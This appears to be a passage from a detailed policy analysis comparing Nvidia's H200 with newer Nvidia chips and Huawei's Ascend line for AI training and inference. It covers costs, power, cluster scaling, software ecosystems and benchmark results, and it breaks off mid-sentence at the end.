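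Training in 4 bits would also raise the extra cost of using H200s well above 50 percent. At peak speed, each B300 server would do the work of 6.75 H200 servers. More realistically, the measured advantage is 4.2 times, which means training on H200s would cost 2.7 times as much if a B300 in a 72-chip rack costs about the same as one in an ordinary server. Nvidia calculated from rental prices and measured training times that the GB200 delivers almost twice the H100's performance per dollar, so using the older chip costs nearly 100 percent more.

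The estimate that using H200s costs 50 percent more does not hold for Rubin. One Rubin chip matches 8.8 H200s at peak 8-bit performance, and it would have to cost about five times as much as a B300 to keep the H200's extra cost down to 50 percent. If a Rubin chip cost twice as much as a B300, the H200 cluster would cost 3.3 times as much as the Rubin cluster, or 2.2 times as much using the low end of Rubin's measured advantage.

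The estimate was therefore reasonable for a Chinese developer paying near-American prices in 2025 and competing with developers who train on Blackwell chips at 8-bit precision. By late 2026, two to three times the cost is more realistic for a Chinese developer competing with the best-equipped American ones. A large company with state support might still be able to afford that, and the institute expected Beijing to subsidize part of the difference.

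### Matching 100,000 B200s

At peak 8-bit or 16-bit speeds, 100,000 B200s do as much arithmetic as about 227,000 H200s. The B200 servers would draw up to 179 megawatts, and the H200 servers up to 290 megawatts, 62 percent more. About 26,000 Rubins would match either group's peak 8-bit speed and draw only 64 megawatts. If the American developer trained in 4 bits, the measured speedup of 3.2 times means that matching its 100,000 B200s would take 320,000 H200s, drawing about 408 megawatts.

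Slower chips can replace faster ones because pretraining is easy to divide among many chips. Engineers give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group calculates how its copy's weights should change, and the groups average these changes before the next step. If each chip takes 2.27 times as long, a cluster with 2.27 times as many chips can process the same amount of text in the same time.

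Clusters of nearly this size already exist. In June 2025, the American company xAI had about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in its Colossus data centers, according to the Institute for Progress. Together, those Hopper chips had about the same peak speed as 88,000 B200s, although xAI may not have used all of them to train a single model.

Adding chips brings diminishing returns, because each chip has less work to do between exchanges of data. When Nvidia increased a Blackwell cluster from 512 to 5,120 chips, training became only 8.5 times as fast. If efficiency kept falling at that rate, the larger H200 cluster would need about 6 percent more chips, or roughly 241,000 instead of 227,000.

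The loss can be much larger. Doubling the number of GB300s from 4,096 to 8,192 cut the training time for DeepSeek-V3 only from 3.09 to 2.02 minutes, according to results published by Wccftech, a hardware news site. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a better efficiency of about 97 percent in a smaller test, which went from 256 to 1,024 Rubin chips. Tests that finish in a few minutes probably exaggerate the loss for long training runs, which have far more work to divide among the chips. But long runs also have a limit, because once each step includes enough text, adding more barely improves the corrections to the model.

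At 227,000 chips, the network could become a bottleneck. Experts told the institute that some penalty may appear in pretraining clusters of well over 100,000 chips. A Chinese developer using H200s to match an American developer's 100,000 B200s might face a penalty that the American developer avoids.

More chips also mean more failures. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes, and a cluster of 227,000 about every 12 minutes. Engineers save the model's state regularly so that they can resume after a failure, but the cluster still loses the work done since the last save. A single failure can disable fewer chips in the H200's smaller servers than in the newer chips' 72-chip racks, where it can disable the whole rack for a training job. This is one reason that Nvidia recommends leaving part of each rack out of the job.

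A developer short of chips or electricity can train for longer instead. A run that takes 90 days on 100,000 B200s would take about 205 days on 100,000 H200s, and the finished model would compete with newer ones. Reinforcement learning adds another kind of delay because the model has to generate each attempt one token at a time. Running more copies of the model produces more attempts at once but does not finish a long attempt any sooner.

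### How quickly the H200 is falling behind

The H200's processor design dates from 2022, and developers have typically trained their leading models on each generation of chips for about four years, according to the Institute for Progress. In December 2025, the institute found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips. It expected the H200 to remain useful for frontier training throughout 2026 and possibly well beyond.

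Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's 16-bit speeds double every 1.43 years. At that pace, the H200 is 1.7 years behind the B200 and B300 in 16-bit speed and 2.9 years behind Rubin. In 8-bit speed, it is about 4.5 years behind Rubin. That is longer than the actual time between the two designs, because Rubin's 8-bit speed improved faster than the long-term trend.

The gap between the best chip available in the United States and the best one Nvidia may sell to China has also grown quickly. Rubin has a TPP of 140,000, which is 8.8 times the H200's, while the B300's is 3.54 times the H200's. This increase is larger than the trend would predict for a single year, which is about 62 percent based on a doubling time of 1.43 years. The January rule's limit of 21,000 is fixed, so the gap will keep widening as chips improve unless the US government changes the limit.

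The cost of relying on H200s should grow more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per dollar improves by about 41 percent a year. If that continues and the H200's price stays the same, the cost of computing on H200s relative to Nvidia's newest chips will double about every two years.

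## How the H200 compares with Huawei's and other Chinese chips

Nvidia cannot sell its main Blackwell and Rubin chips to China, so a Chinese developer's main alternative to the H200 is Huawei's Ascend series. The H200's peak 16-bit speed is about 1.2 times that of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, and 1.8 times that of the newer Ascend 950DT. The H200's lead in actual training is probably larger, because Nvidia's software is more mature.

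### Ascend specifications and roadmap

Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions, which share a processor but have different memory. It designed the 950PR, which has slower and cheaper memory, for recommendation systems and for the stage of inference in which a model reads the prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and is for training models and generating text. The numbers in parentheses are ratios to the H200's figures.

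| | H200 | 910C | 950PR | 950DT | 960 (planned) | 970 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 989.5 | 800 (0.81) | 486 (0.49) | 547 (0.55) | not given | not given |
| 8-bit speed (teraFLOP/s) | 1,979 | none | 919 (0.46) | 1,034 (0.52) | 2,000 (1.0) | 4,000 (2.0) |
| TPP | 15,832 | 12,800 (0.81) | 7,776 (0.49) | 8,752 (0.55) | 16,000 (1.0) | 32,000 (2.0) |
| Memory (GB) | 141 | 128 (0.91) | 128 (0.91) | 144 (1.0) | 288 (2.0) | 288 (2.0) |
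| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 4.8 | 3.2 (0.67) | 1.6 (0.33) | 4.0 (0.83) | 9.6 (2.0) | 14.4 (3.0) |
| Links (TB/s) | 0.9 | 0.78 (0.87) | 2.0 (2.2) | 2.0 (2.2) | 2.2 (2.4) | 4.0 (4.4) |

The 910C's TPP of about 12,800 comes from figures by the investment research firm Bernstein and implies 800 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits. The 950's speeds are from Huawei's white paper, as listed by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood, and are for the fastest version of each chip. The 960 and 970 speeds are targets that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, announced in his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives their memory and link specifications.

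The 910C supports 8-bit whole numbers but not 8-bit decimal numbers, which developers use for 8-bit training. Developers who can train in 8 bits double their speed on an H200 but gain no speed on a 910C, so for them the H200 goes from 1.2 times as fast as the 910C to 2.5 times as fast.

Only the larger version of Huawei's 950DT matches the H200's memory capacity. Huawei also lists a 96 GB version, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, assumes that the 950DTs shipping in 2026 will be that version.

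The Ascend 960 would be the first Huawei chip to match the H200's specifications. In December 2025, McGuire expected it in the fourth quarter of 2027, the date on Huawei's roadmap at the time. Huawei has since moved the 960DT, the training version, up to the first quarter of 2027, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If Huawei meets that date, it will have matched the H200's specifications less than three years after the H200 went on sale. The 970, due in late 2028, would come close to Nvidia's B200 about four years after that chip arrived.

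### Why the 950 scores below the 910C

The 950DT is newer than the 910C, but its TPP is about a third lower, mainly because Huawei made the processor smaller. Both chips combine two dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Epoch AI puts the 910C's dies at about 665 square millimeters each and the 950's at about 400.

Smaller dies are easier to manufacture because a defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. This matters more for the 950 than for the 910C. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, but Huawei is now expected to rely much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, whose production process is less mature.

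By a rough calculation, Huawei might get more than twice as much computing power from each silicon wafer with the 950 as with the 910C, because the 950's dies are smaller. In an example about phone chips, Epoch AI assumes a defect rate at which 70 percent of dies measuring 137 square millimeters work. At that rate, about 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's. A wafer also has room for about 1.7 times as many of the 950's dies, so it would produce 3.3 times as many good ones. That would more than make up for the 950's lower TPP, which is a third less per chip. SMIC's actual defect rate may be quite different, but smaller dies help at any defect rate.

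McGuire also sees the lower TPP as a possible sign of manufacturing problems. He suggests that TSMC, rather than SMIC, may have made most or all of the dies in Huawei's 910B and 910C chips.

The 950DT is about a third slower than the 910C at 16 bits, but its lower TPP doesn't make it worse for every kind of training. A developer who trains in 8 bits can use 1,034 teraFLOP/s on the 950DT, compared with 800 at 16 bits on the 910C. At 4 bits, the 950DT does 2,007 teraFLOP/s, about as fast as the H200 at 8 bits, though 4-bit training still seems to be rare.

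### What Chinese developers could buy by late 2026

The 910C was Huawei's most widely used training chip. By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems with up to 384 of these chips each, up from about 300 systems a year earlier.

The 950PR went into mass production in early 2026, and a card containing a slower version of it went on sale in March. That version does 425 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and TrendForce cites a report that the card draws 600 watts. It therefore does about half as much arithmetic per watt as an H200.

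The 950DT took longer. Xu told reporters in September 2026 that systems built with it were still being tested and that large-scale supply would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). TechNode reported the same day that Ascend 950 systems had "entered commercial use." Both statements could be true if the systems in use contained the 950PR.

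The first computing cluster built with the 950DT opened in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). It cost about $150 million and serves customers outside China. Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 per 950DT, so the whole budget would have bought at most about 7,500 chips. At 8 bits, their combined peak speed would equal that of about 3,900 H200s.

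Huawei was also deploying and testing a far larger cluster of 256,000 cards. If these are all 950DTs, the finished cluster would match about 134,000 H200s in peak 8-bit speed. It would use 80 percent of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so it was probably far from complete.

Other Chinese companies' chips are harder to compare with the H200. McGuire puts the Siyuan 590, the best chip from the Chinese designer Cambricon in late 2025, at 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100. The A100 does 312 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, so the Siyuan 590 would do about 250 and have a TPP of about 4,000, a quarter of the H200's. Alibaba (whose chip unit is T-Head), Baidu and Biren are increasing production of their own AI chips. Reliable figures for these chips' arithmetic speeds are hard to find, so any ratio to the H200 would be a guess.

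### Making up for weaker chips with larger systems

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system uses fast links to connect 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 chips.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | 781 | 2,500 | 0.31 |
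| 16-bit speed per system (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Total link speed (TB/s) | 301 | 130 | 2.3 |
| Power (kW) | about 560 | about 145 | 3.9 |
| 16-bit speed per kilowatt (teraFLOP/s) | about 540 | about 1,240 | 0.43 |

Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's, but it uses 5.3 times as many chips and nearly four times as much electricity. The electricity comparison is based on commonly cited estimates of each system's power use.

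The comparison also depends on precision. At 8 bits, the Nvidia rack's peak speed doubles to 360 petaFLOP/s. The CloudMatrix has no faster 8-bit mode for training, so it stays at 300 and loses its lead.

About 303 H200s, or 38 eight-chip servers, would match the CloudMatrix's 16-bit speed. The servers would draw about 390 kilowatts, not counting the network between them. The H200's advantage in power use is therefore smaller than Blackwell's, but still substantial.

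The CloudMatrix does better on networking. Each 910C can exchange data with any of the other 383 chips at 0.78 TB/s, while an H200's connection drops to about 0.1 TB/s outside its eight-chip server. The faster connection makes it easier to split a very large model across many 910Cs. For groups of up to 384 chips, these speeds don't support Tang and Tran's view that the H200 has the advantage in networking across large clusters.

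Prices suggest that buyers still value H200s for more than their peak speed. Lockwood lists the CloudMatrix at $8.2 million, or about $27,000 per H200's worth of 16-bit speed. An H200 cost more than $110,000 at the asking prices reported in mainland China in October 2026. The prices may date from different times, and Beijing's import restrictions had made H200s scarce, but a fourfold difference is hard to explain if buyers consider the chips interchangeable.

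Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 950DTs in 160 cabinets. Xu said in his keynote that it would deliver 6.7 times as much computing power as the Rubin rack that Nvidia was planning. That rack has 72 Rubin chips, so Huawei would be using 114 times as many. The SuperPoD would also take up more floor space. Peddie, in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super*, compares its 160 cabinets with five Nvidia racks that would have slightly more 4-bit speed. At the dense speed Nvidia now gives for training on Rubin, matching the SuperPoD would take about seven racks.

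The links between the SuperPoD's chips are also less uniform than in the CloudMatrix. Each rack holds 64 chips, each pod has 16 racks (1,024 chips), and another layer of switches connects eight pods. The advertised link speed of 2 TB/s is how fast each chip can exchange data with the shared network, but two distant chips may exchange data much more slowly when the network is busy. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show the size of this slowdown.

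Huawei does have an advantage over Nvidia in the connections between racks. *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (母, 2026), a Chinese account of Xu's briefing, reports that he told journalists the links between Huawei's racks reach 0.8 TB/s, while a Blackwell chip's connection drops from 1.8 TB/s inside its rack to 0.2 TB/s outside. Huawei also uses one communication protocol throughout. Its chip scientist Liao Heng said that passing data from the fast network to the wider one takes about 150 nanoseconds, compared with at least a microsecond when a system must translate between two protocols.

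### Had Huawei caught up?

Before the H200 decision, White House officials reportedly concluded that Huawei had caught up with Nvidia. McGuire, who opposed the decision, agrees that concern about Huawei's competitiveness partly drove it. But McGuire argues that Huawei was falling further behind, although both sides could cite the same hardware as evidence.

The argument that Huawei had caught up is based on comparing whole systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix has greater 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, and connects more chips on its fast network. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes Huawei as a generation behind in chips but "arguably a generation ahead" in systems of this kind.

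The critics compare individual chips. McGuire calculates that the best American chips had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, and expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI puts the current gap at about seven times because it compares 4-bit speeds. The choice of precision makes a large difference:

| Nvidia chip's speed divided by the 950DT's | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
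|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 1.8 | 1.9 | no 4-bit mode |
| B300 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Rubin | 7.3 | 17 | 17 |

McGuire's forecast may also be slightly too high now that Huawei has brought the 960DT forward. That chip's TPP would be 25 percent higher than the 910C's, which would narrow a seventeenfold gap to about fourteenfold.

Comparing individual chips is the better guide to China's total computing power, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, as Xu himself said in September 2026. A CloudMatrix needs five times as many chips as an Nvidia rack, and every large system uses up chips that another customer wanted. The difference would hardly matter if Huawei had plenty of chips and China had plenty of electricity. Comparing whole systems is more useful for judging whether one well-supplied Chinese developer could train a large model on Ascends.

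### Training on Ascend chips

Reports that a company has "trained" a model on Chinese chips can refer to very different amounts of work. Pretraining a model from scratch occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with a much smaller set of examples.

Pretraining a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, at six operations per weight per token. If 910Cs ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, 6,000 of them would need about 51 days. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would take sixteen 910Cs about three hours. Pretraining is a much harder test of the hardware and software, because all 6,000 chips have to work together for weeks.

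Huawei has shown that full pretraining on Ascend chips is possible. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei trained a very large model on about 6,000 Ascends at 30 percent utilization, and reports that it performed comparably to DeepSeek-R1, one of China's best models at the time. Huawei's model is a mixture of experts, made up of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. Such models need less computation for their size, but the chips have to exchange a lot of data to send each token to the right experts.

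The researchers reduced these delays by reorganizing the exchanges between chips and using memory more carefully. They also simulated different versions of the model before training, which saved expensive experiments, and chose its dimensions to suit the hardware. A developer moving an existing design to Ascends might therefore not do as well.

A utilization of 30 percent is respectable for this kind of model. Nvidia's engineers reached about a third of the GB300's peak 8-bit speed on DeepSeek-V3, another large mixture-of-experts model. However, a slower chip is easier to keep busy because it needs less data per second, so similar percentages don't mean the software is equally good.

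Huawei's engineers later raised utilization by 35 percent in relative terms for a smaller model, according to *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). If they started from the larger model's 30 percent, they reached about 40 percent. Part of the gain came from the model's smaller size, which let them divide the experts among fewer chips and reduce communication.

DeepSeek had a much worse experience training its R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's success with Pangu is consistent with this because Huawei designed the chips, software and model together, while DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek's experience is probably the better guide to what H200s are worth to most Chinese developers, though it involved older chips and software than developers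 had by late 2026.

DeepSeek found that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100. According to the headline of a report that Lockwood cites, DeepSeek was measuring inference. The result doesn't show how well thousands of 910Cs work together over weeks of training, though some people, including McGuire, cite it as evidence about training.

By September 2026, Huawei was promising more than it could yet demonstrate. Xu said that AI companies' tests of training on the 950DT had gone well and that he expected a lot of model training to move to it from 2027. Liao said that six or seven leading Chinese labs would aim to train models with 10 to 40 trillion weights over the next two years, and that Huawei had sized its 256,000-card cluster for such models. These are forecasts from a company selling the chips, and frontier-scale pretraining on the 950DT by outside customers would be much stronger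 evidence.

### CUDA and CANN

Developers usually write AI programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which lets them describe a model without knowing how the chip works. The framework calls small programs called kernels, each performing one step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia's platform for writing and running kernels is CUDA, and the equivalent for Huawei's chips is CANN, which Huawei first released in 2018.

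A developer who uses only standard PyTorch functions may be able to switch to Ascends with modest changes, as long as Huawei provides a good kernel for every step. Leading AI companies have a harder time because they write many of their own kernels to get more speed out of their chips. To move a training run to Ascends, their engineers have to do several things:

- They rewrite the custom kernels for a different processor.
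- They choose new ways to divide the model among chips, because the Ascends' memory and links are different.
- On the 910C, they replace any 8-bit arithmetic with 16-bit arithmetic.
- They check that the model still learns properly, since small numerical differences can spoil a long run.

This work has no standard price, but a rough example shows how the costs compare. At the CloudMatrix's price per chip, 6,000 910Cs cost about $128 million. If a company replaces its chips every four years, leaving them idle for three months while engineers move the software wastes about $8 million. If the chips then reach 30 percent utilization instead of the 40 percent possible with well-tuned software, the company needs another 2,000 chips, costing about $43 million, to finish on time. Lasting inefficiency can therefore cost far more than the move itself. A failed run can cost even more if a competitor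 releases a better model in the meantime.

The same loss of efficiency would widen the H200's lead. If utilization were 40 percent on the H200 and 30 percent on the Ascends, one H200 would do as much 16-bit training as 1.6 910Cs or 2.4 950DTs. These percentages are illustrative, and a team that knows Ascends well could do better than 30 percent.

Huawei has made its newer chips easier to program. Earlier Ascends apply each instruction to a whole block of numbers at once, which is efficient but requires programmers to arrange data in neat blocks. Nvidia's chips let programmers write instructions for many separate threads, each handling a small piece of data. The Ascend 950 supports both methods. It can also fetch data from memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which wastes less bandwidth when the data is scattered. Programmers will still have to rewrite and tune their CUDA kernels,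 but they can keep more of the original structure.

Huawei is also opening up its software. In 2025, Xu promised to publish most of CANN's code by the end of the year, along with the interfaces to its compiler, the program that translates developers' code into instructions for the chip. Huawei (2026) says it has made CANN fully open source and that CANN works with PyTorch and other popular tools, including Triton, which developers use to write kernels for different chips. Outside engineers can now fix some problems themselves instead of waiting for Huawei.

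Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind CUDA and says that Chinese labs use Nvidia chips when they can get them. It also says the gap could close as the chip shortage pushes more Chinese developers onto Ascends. Leading AI companies helped Nvidia improve CUDA by finding its weaknesses, and these developers could do the same for Huawei. Large H200 imports would slow that process by giving them less reason to switch.

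## How the chips compare at running models

Huawei's 950DT has about half the H200's arithmetic speed but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth. Running a finished model depends more on memory bandwidth than pretraining does, so Chinese chips can replace H200s more easily in this work. DeepSeek published figures from its live service in December 2026 that support this, though they also show that how easily the chips can replace H200s depends heavily on how many users share each chip.

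### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

In the first stage of inference, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed limits how fast they can do it. They also store intermediate results for every token (the KV cache) so that they don't have to process the prompt again. In the second stage, called decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. Memory bandwidth is usually the limit here, because for each token the chips have to read both the weights and the user's KV cache.

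GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has 744 billion weights and uses about 40 billion of them for each token, according to SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*. At 8 bits per weight, the chips must read about 42 GB from memory per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. Eight H200s can together read 38.4 TB/s, so they can generate at most 38,400 ÷ 42 = 914 tokens per second for one user. Processing a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 40 billion × 100,000 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP, or about half a second for the eight chips at their peak 8-bit speed.

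The same calculation for eight of each chip gives these limits:

| Eight chips | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Shortest time to read the prompt (seconds) | Most tokens per second, one user | Most tokens per second per user, 32 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 768 | 32 | 3.4 | 762 | 66 |
| H200 | 1,128 | 38.4 | 0.5 | 914 | 80 |
| B200 | 1,440 | 64 | 0.2 | 1,524 | 133 |
| Ascend 910C | 1,024 | 25.6 | 0.6 | 610 | 53 |
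| Ascend 950DT | 1,152 | 32 | 1.0 | 762 | 66 |

The 910C's reading time assumes that the chip computes with 8-bit whole numbers at twice its 16-bit speed. All the reading times leave out the time needed to compare the prompt's tokens with one another, which adds a lot for long prompts.

The H20 and the 950DT have the same maximum writing speed, 17 percent below the H200's. The 950DT takes about twice as long as the H200 to read a prompt, and the H20 takes almost seven times as long. After loading the model, the H20 has only 24 GB left for KV caches.

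Serving many users at once affects the limits for GLM-5 differently than for the earlier 70-billion-weight example, which used every weight for every token. GLM-5 has 256 experts and uses eight, or about 3 percent, for each token. If it chose experts at random for 32 users' tokens, it would need about 64 percent of the experts at each step, and the chips would have to read about 482 GB instead of the 42 GB for one user. Eight H200s could then write at most 80 tokens per second for each user, or about 2,550 in total, which is only 2.8 times as many as they could write for one user.

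Once there are about 100 simultaneous users, their tokens use nearly every expert, so adding users no longer increases the amount of weights read. Each further user adds output and takes little extra time until the KV caches fill the memory or arithmetic becomes the limit. A provider therefore wants to serve as many users at once as possible, but adding users makes each of them wait longer for every token.

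Developers can exceed these limits with speculative decoding. A small, fast predictor guesses the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are right, the chips generate several tokens each time they read the weights.

### Measured speeds and costs

SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures how many tokens each chip processes at different speeds per user. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis ran GLM-5 on eight H200s at 8-bit precision, with speculative decoding, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The throughput includes prompt tokens, so the model generates only about one in nine of the tokens counted.

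| Requests at once | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 348 | $1.13 |
| 8 | 60 | 490 | $0.80 |
| 16 | 40 | 676 | $0.58 |
| 32 | 25 | 852 | $0.46 |
| 64 | 21 | 847 | $0.46 |

Going from 4 requests to 32 cut the cost by more than half, but it also cut the speed for each user by more than two-thirds. Going beyond 32 requests brought no further gains on the H200s.

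The measured speeds are far below the theoretical limits. With four users, memory bandwidth would allow about 360 tokens per second each, even without speculative decoding, but the H200s reached 84. One reason is that the same chips also have to process new prompts, which interrupts text generation. Another is that the software runs thousands of small programs one after another, and each has to start, finish and synchronize with the other chips. SemiAnalysis tested software called TileRT that merges these into one continuous program. On eight B200s, it reached about 500 tokens per second, which is 3.6 times the best conventional 8-bit result but a third of the limit. TileRT serves only one user at a time.

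SemiAnalysis has published results for four types of chip running DeepSeek-R1 at nearly the same speed, 76 to 78 tokens per second per user. The H200 and MI325X results come from its *DeepSeek R1 — H200 vs MI325X*, and the other two come from its comparison of the B200 with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip rack. All four tests appear to use 8-bit numbers and the same prompt and answer lengths as the GLM-5 test.

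| | Tokens per second per chip | Ratio to the H200 | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI325X | 607 | 0.7 | $0.50 |
| H200 | 885 | 1.0 | $0.38 |
| B200 | 2,423 | 2.7 | $0.20 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 5,749 | 6.5 | $0.09 |

The costs are based on the assumption that a large American cloud company owns the chips, at about $1.20 an hour for an H200. A Chinese company that paid the asking prices of October 2026 would have much higher costs.

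The MI325X has better specifications than the H200 but processed 31 percent fewer tokens. At 35 tokens per second per user, it processed half as many as the H200. This is strong evidence that AMD's software wastes much of the chip's potential, at least on this model.

The B200's lead over the H200 depends on the model and the precision. On GLM-5, with both chips working in 8 bits, the B200 processed 1.7 to 1.9 times as many tokens at matched speeds, roughly in line with its having 1.7 times the H200's memory bandwidth. At high speeds per user, switching the B200 to 4 bits roughly tripled its output, bringing its total lead to about five times. The 4-bit version of the model takes up half the memory, so it fit on four B200s instead of eight, and the chips had half as much data to read.

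The H200 can also store weights in 4 bits, but it has to convert them before calculating. This recovers only part of what it loses by not calculating in 4 bits. On Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, Chinese models with a trillion weights, H200s with 4-bit weights cost 2.7 to 3 times as much per token as B200s calculating in 4 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX*.

MLPerf Inference, the industry's main inference benchmark, gives a similar ratio. In April 2025, Nvidia reported that eight B200s ran Llama 2 70B about three times as fast as eight H200s in a version of the test that requires at least 25 tokens per second for each user. The B200s used 4-bit numbers, so this speedup also reflects both a better chip and a smaller number format.

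*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports a much larger ratio, with the GB200 NVL72 up to 55 times as fast per chip as the H100 at 75 tokens per second per user. Ratios this large usually come from comparing the chips at a speed per user close to the older chip's maximum, where it can serve very few users at once. The H100's smaller memory probably reduced that number further. For typical services, the factor of six or seven in the table is a better guide to the H200's disadvantage.

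### Why 72-chip systems do so well

A chip in the GB200 NVL72 has the same memory bandwidth as an ordinary B200 and about 11 percent more arithmetic speed. In SemiAnalysis' tests, it processed 2.4 times as many tokens as the B200 when each user received 76 tokens per second, and 3.6 times as many when each received 120. Almost all of this gain comes from the links between the chips.

At 8 bits, GLM-5's experts take up about 725 GB. Split over eight B200s, that is about 91 GB per chip, and when the service is busy, each chip has to read nearly all of it at every step, which takes 11 milliseconds. Split over 64 chips, the experts take up 11 GB per chip and can be read in 1.4 milliseconds. Each expert also receives tokens from eight times as many users, so the chip does more useful work with each weight it reads. The freed memory can hold more KV caches.

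The drawback is more traffic between chips, because each token has to reach its experts in every layer of the model. A 72-chip rack keeps this traffic on its fast links, but eight-chip servers have to use the slower network, which cancels much of the gain. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) explain in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that ordinary B200 and B300 servers reach this limit much earlier than the racks.

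The size of the advantage varies with the software and the model. Patel and colleagues found in February 2026 that each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens per second per user, but hardly any more at 130, when there were few enough users to fit easily on eight chips. The large gain SemiAnalysis measured at 120 may reflect better software. On MiniMax M3, a smaller model with about 430 billion weights, ordinary B200 servers outperformed the racks because the program that distributes requests became a bottleneck.

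H200s come in eight-chip servers, so they have the same limitation as the ordinary B200 servers. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 avoids it by connecting all 384 chips with fast links, which partly makes up for the 910C's lower memory bandwidth when serving large mixture-of-experts models.

### Huawei's results with the 910C

Huawei tested DeepSeek-R1 on this system and reported the results in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Using 8-bit whole numbers, each 910C processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second. Each chip generated 1,943 tokens per second when every user had to receive at least 20 tokens per second, and 538 when the minimum was 67.

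A later Huawei paper, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reports 2,400 tokens per second per chip at about 20 tokens per second per user. In one test, the engineers spread the experts over 288 dies, so each die held about one expert per layer. Each chip served 120 users at once.

These 2,400 tokens are not comparable with the H200's 885 in SemiAnalysis's table. Huawei counted only newly written tokens, and the chips did no prompt reading during the measurement. SemiAnalysis also counts prompt tokens, requires almost four times the speed per user and includes the time spent reading prompts and writing output.

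Huawei also reports that the 910C produces more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed than published results show for the H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links. This measure favors chips with less arithmetic speed, but the results show that engineers can use the 910C well when they tune a whole system for one model.

In DeepSeek's inference test, the 910C achieved 60 percent of the H100's performance, although it has 96 percent of the H100's memory bandwidth and 81 percent of its 16-bit speed. Software probably accounts for most of the difference, so later improvements could have narrowed it.

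### DeepSeek's live traffic on the 950DT

On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. The company said this system was already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The service would be fast on any chip. Over two hours, prompts averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, and the model then wrote about 138 tokens per second for each request.

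The wait was short because the chips had already processed most of each prompt. In a long conversation or coding session, each new request repeats nearly everything that came before, so the system can fetch the old KV cache from storage. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, puts the reused share at 97.2 percent. An average request therefore contained only about 2,800 new tokens, and each 950DT could process about 26,000 new tokens per second. This reuse makes the 950DT's weakness in arithmetic matter much less.

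DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with an unnamed rival. At its off-peak prices and 80 percent load, a 950DT would earn 117.9 yuan an hour and the rival 318.1 yuan. 赵 (2026) infers in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code requires a chip of that generation. The price per token is the same for both chips, so the 950DT did about 37 percent as much work per hour.

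This ratio changes a lot with the number of users. A columnist for the Chinese technology site TMTPost read the following writing speeds off DeepSeek's charts, in 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*:
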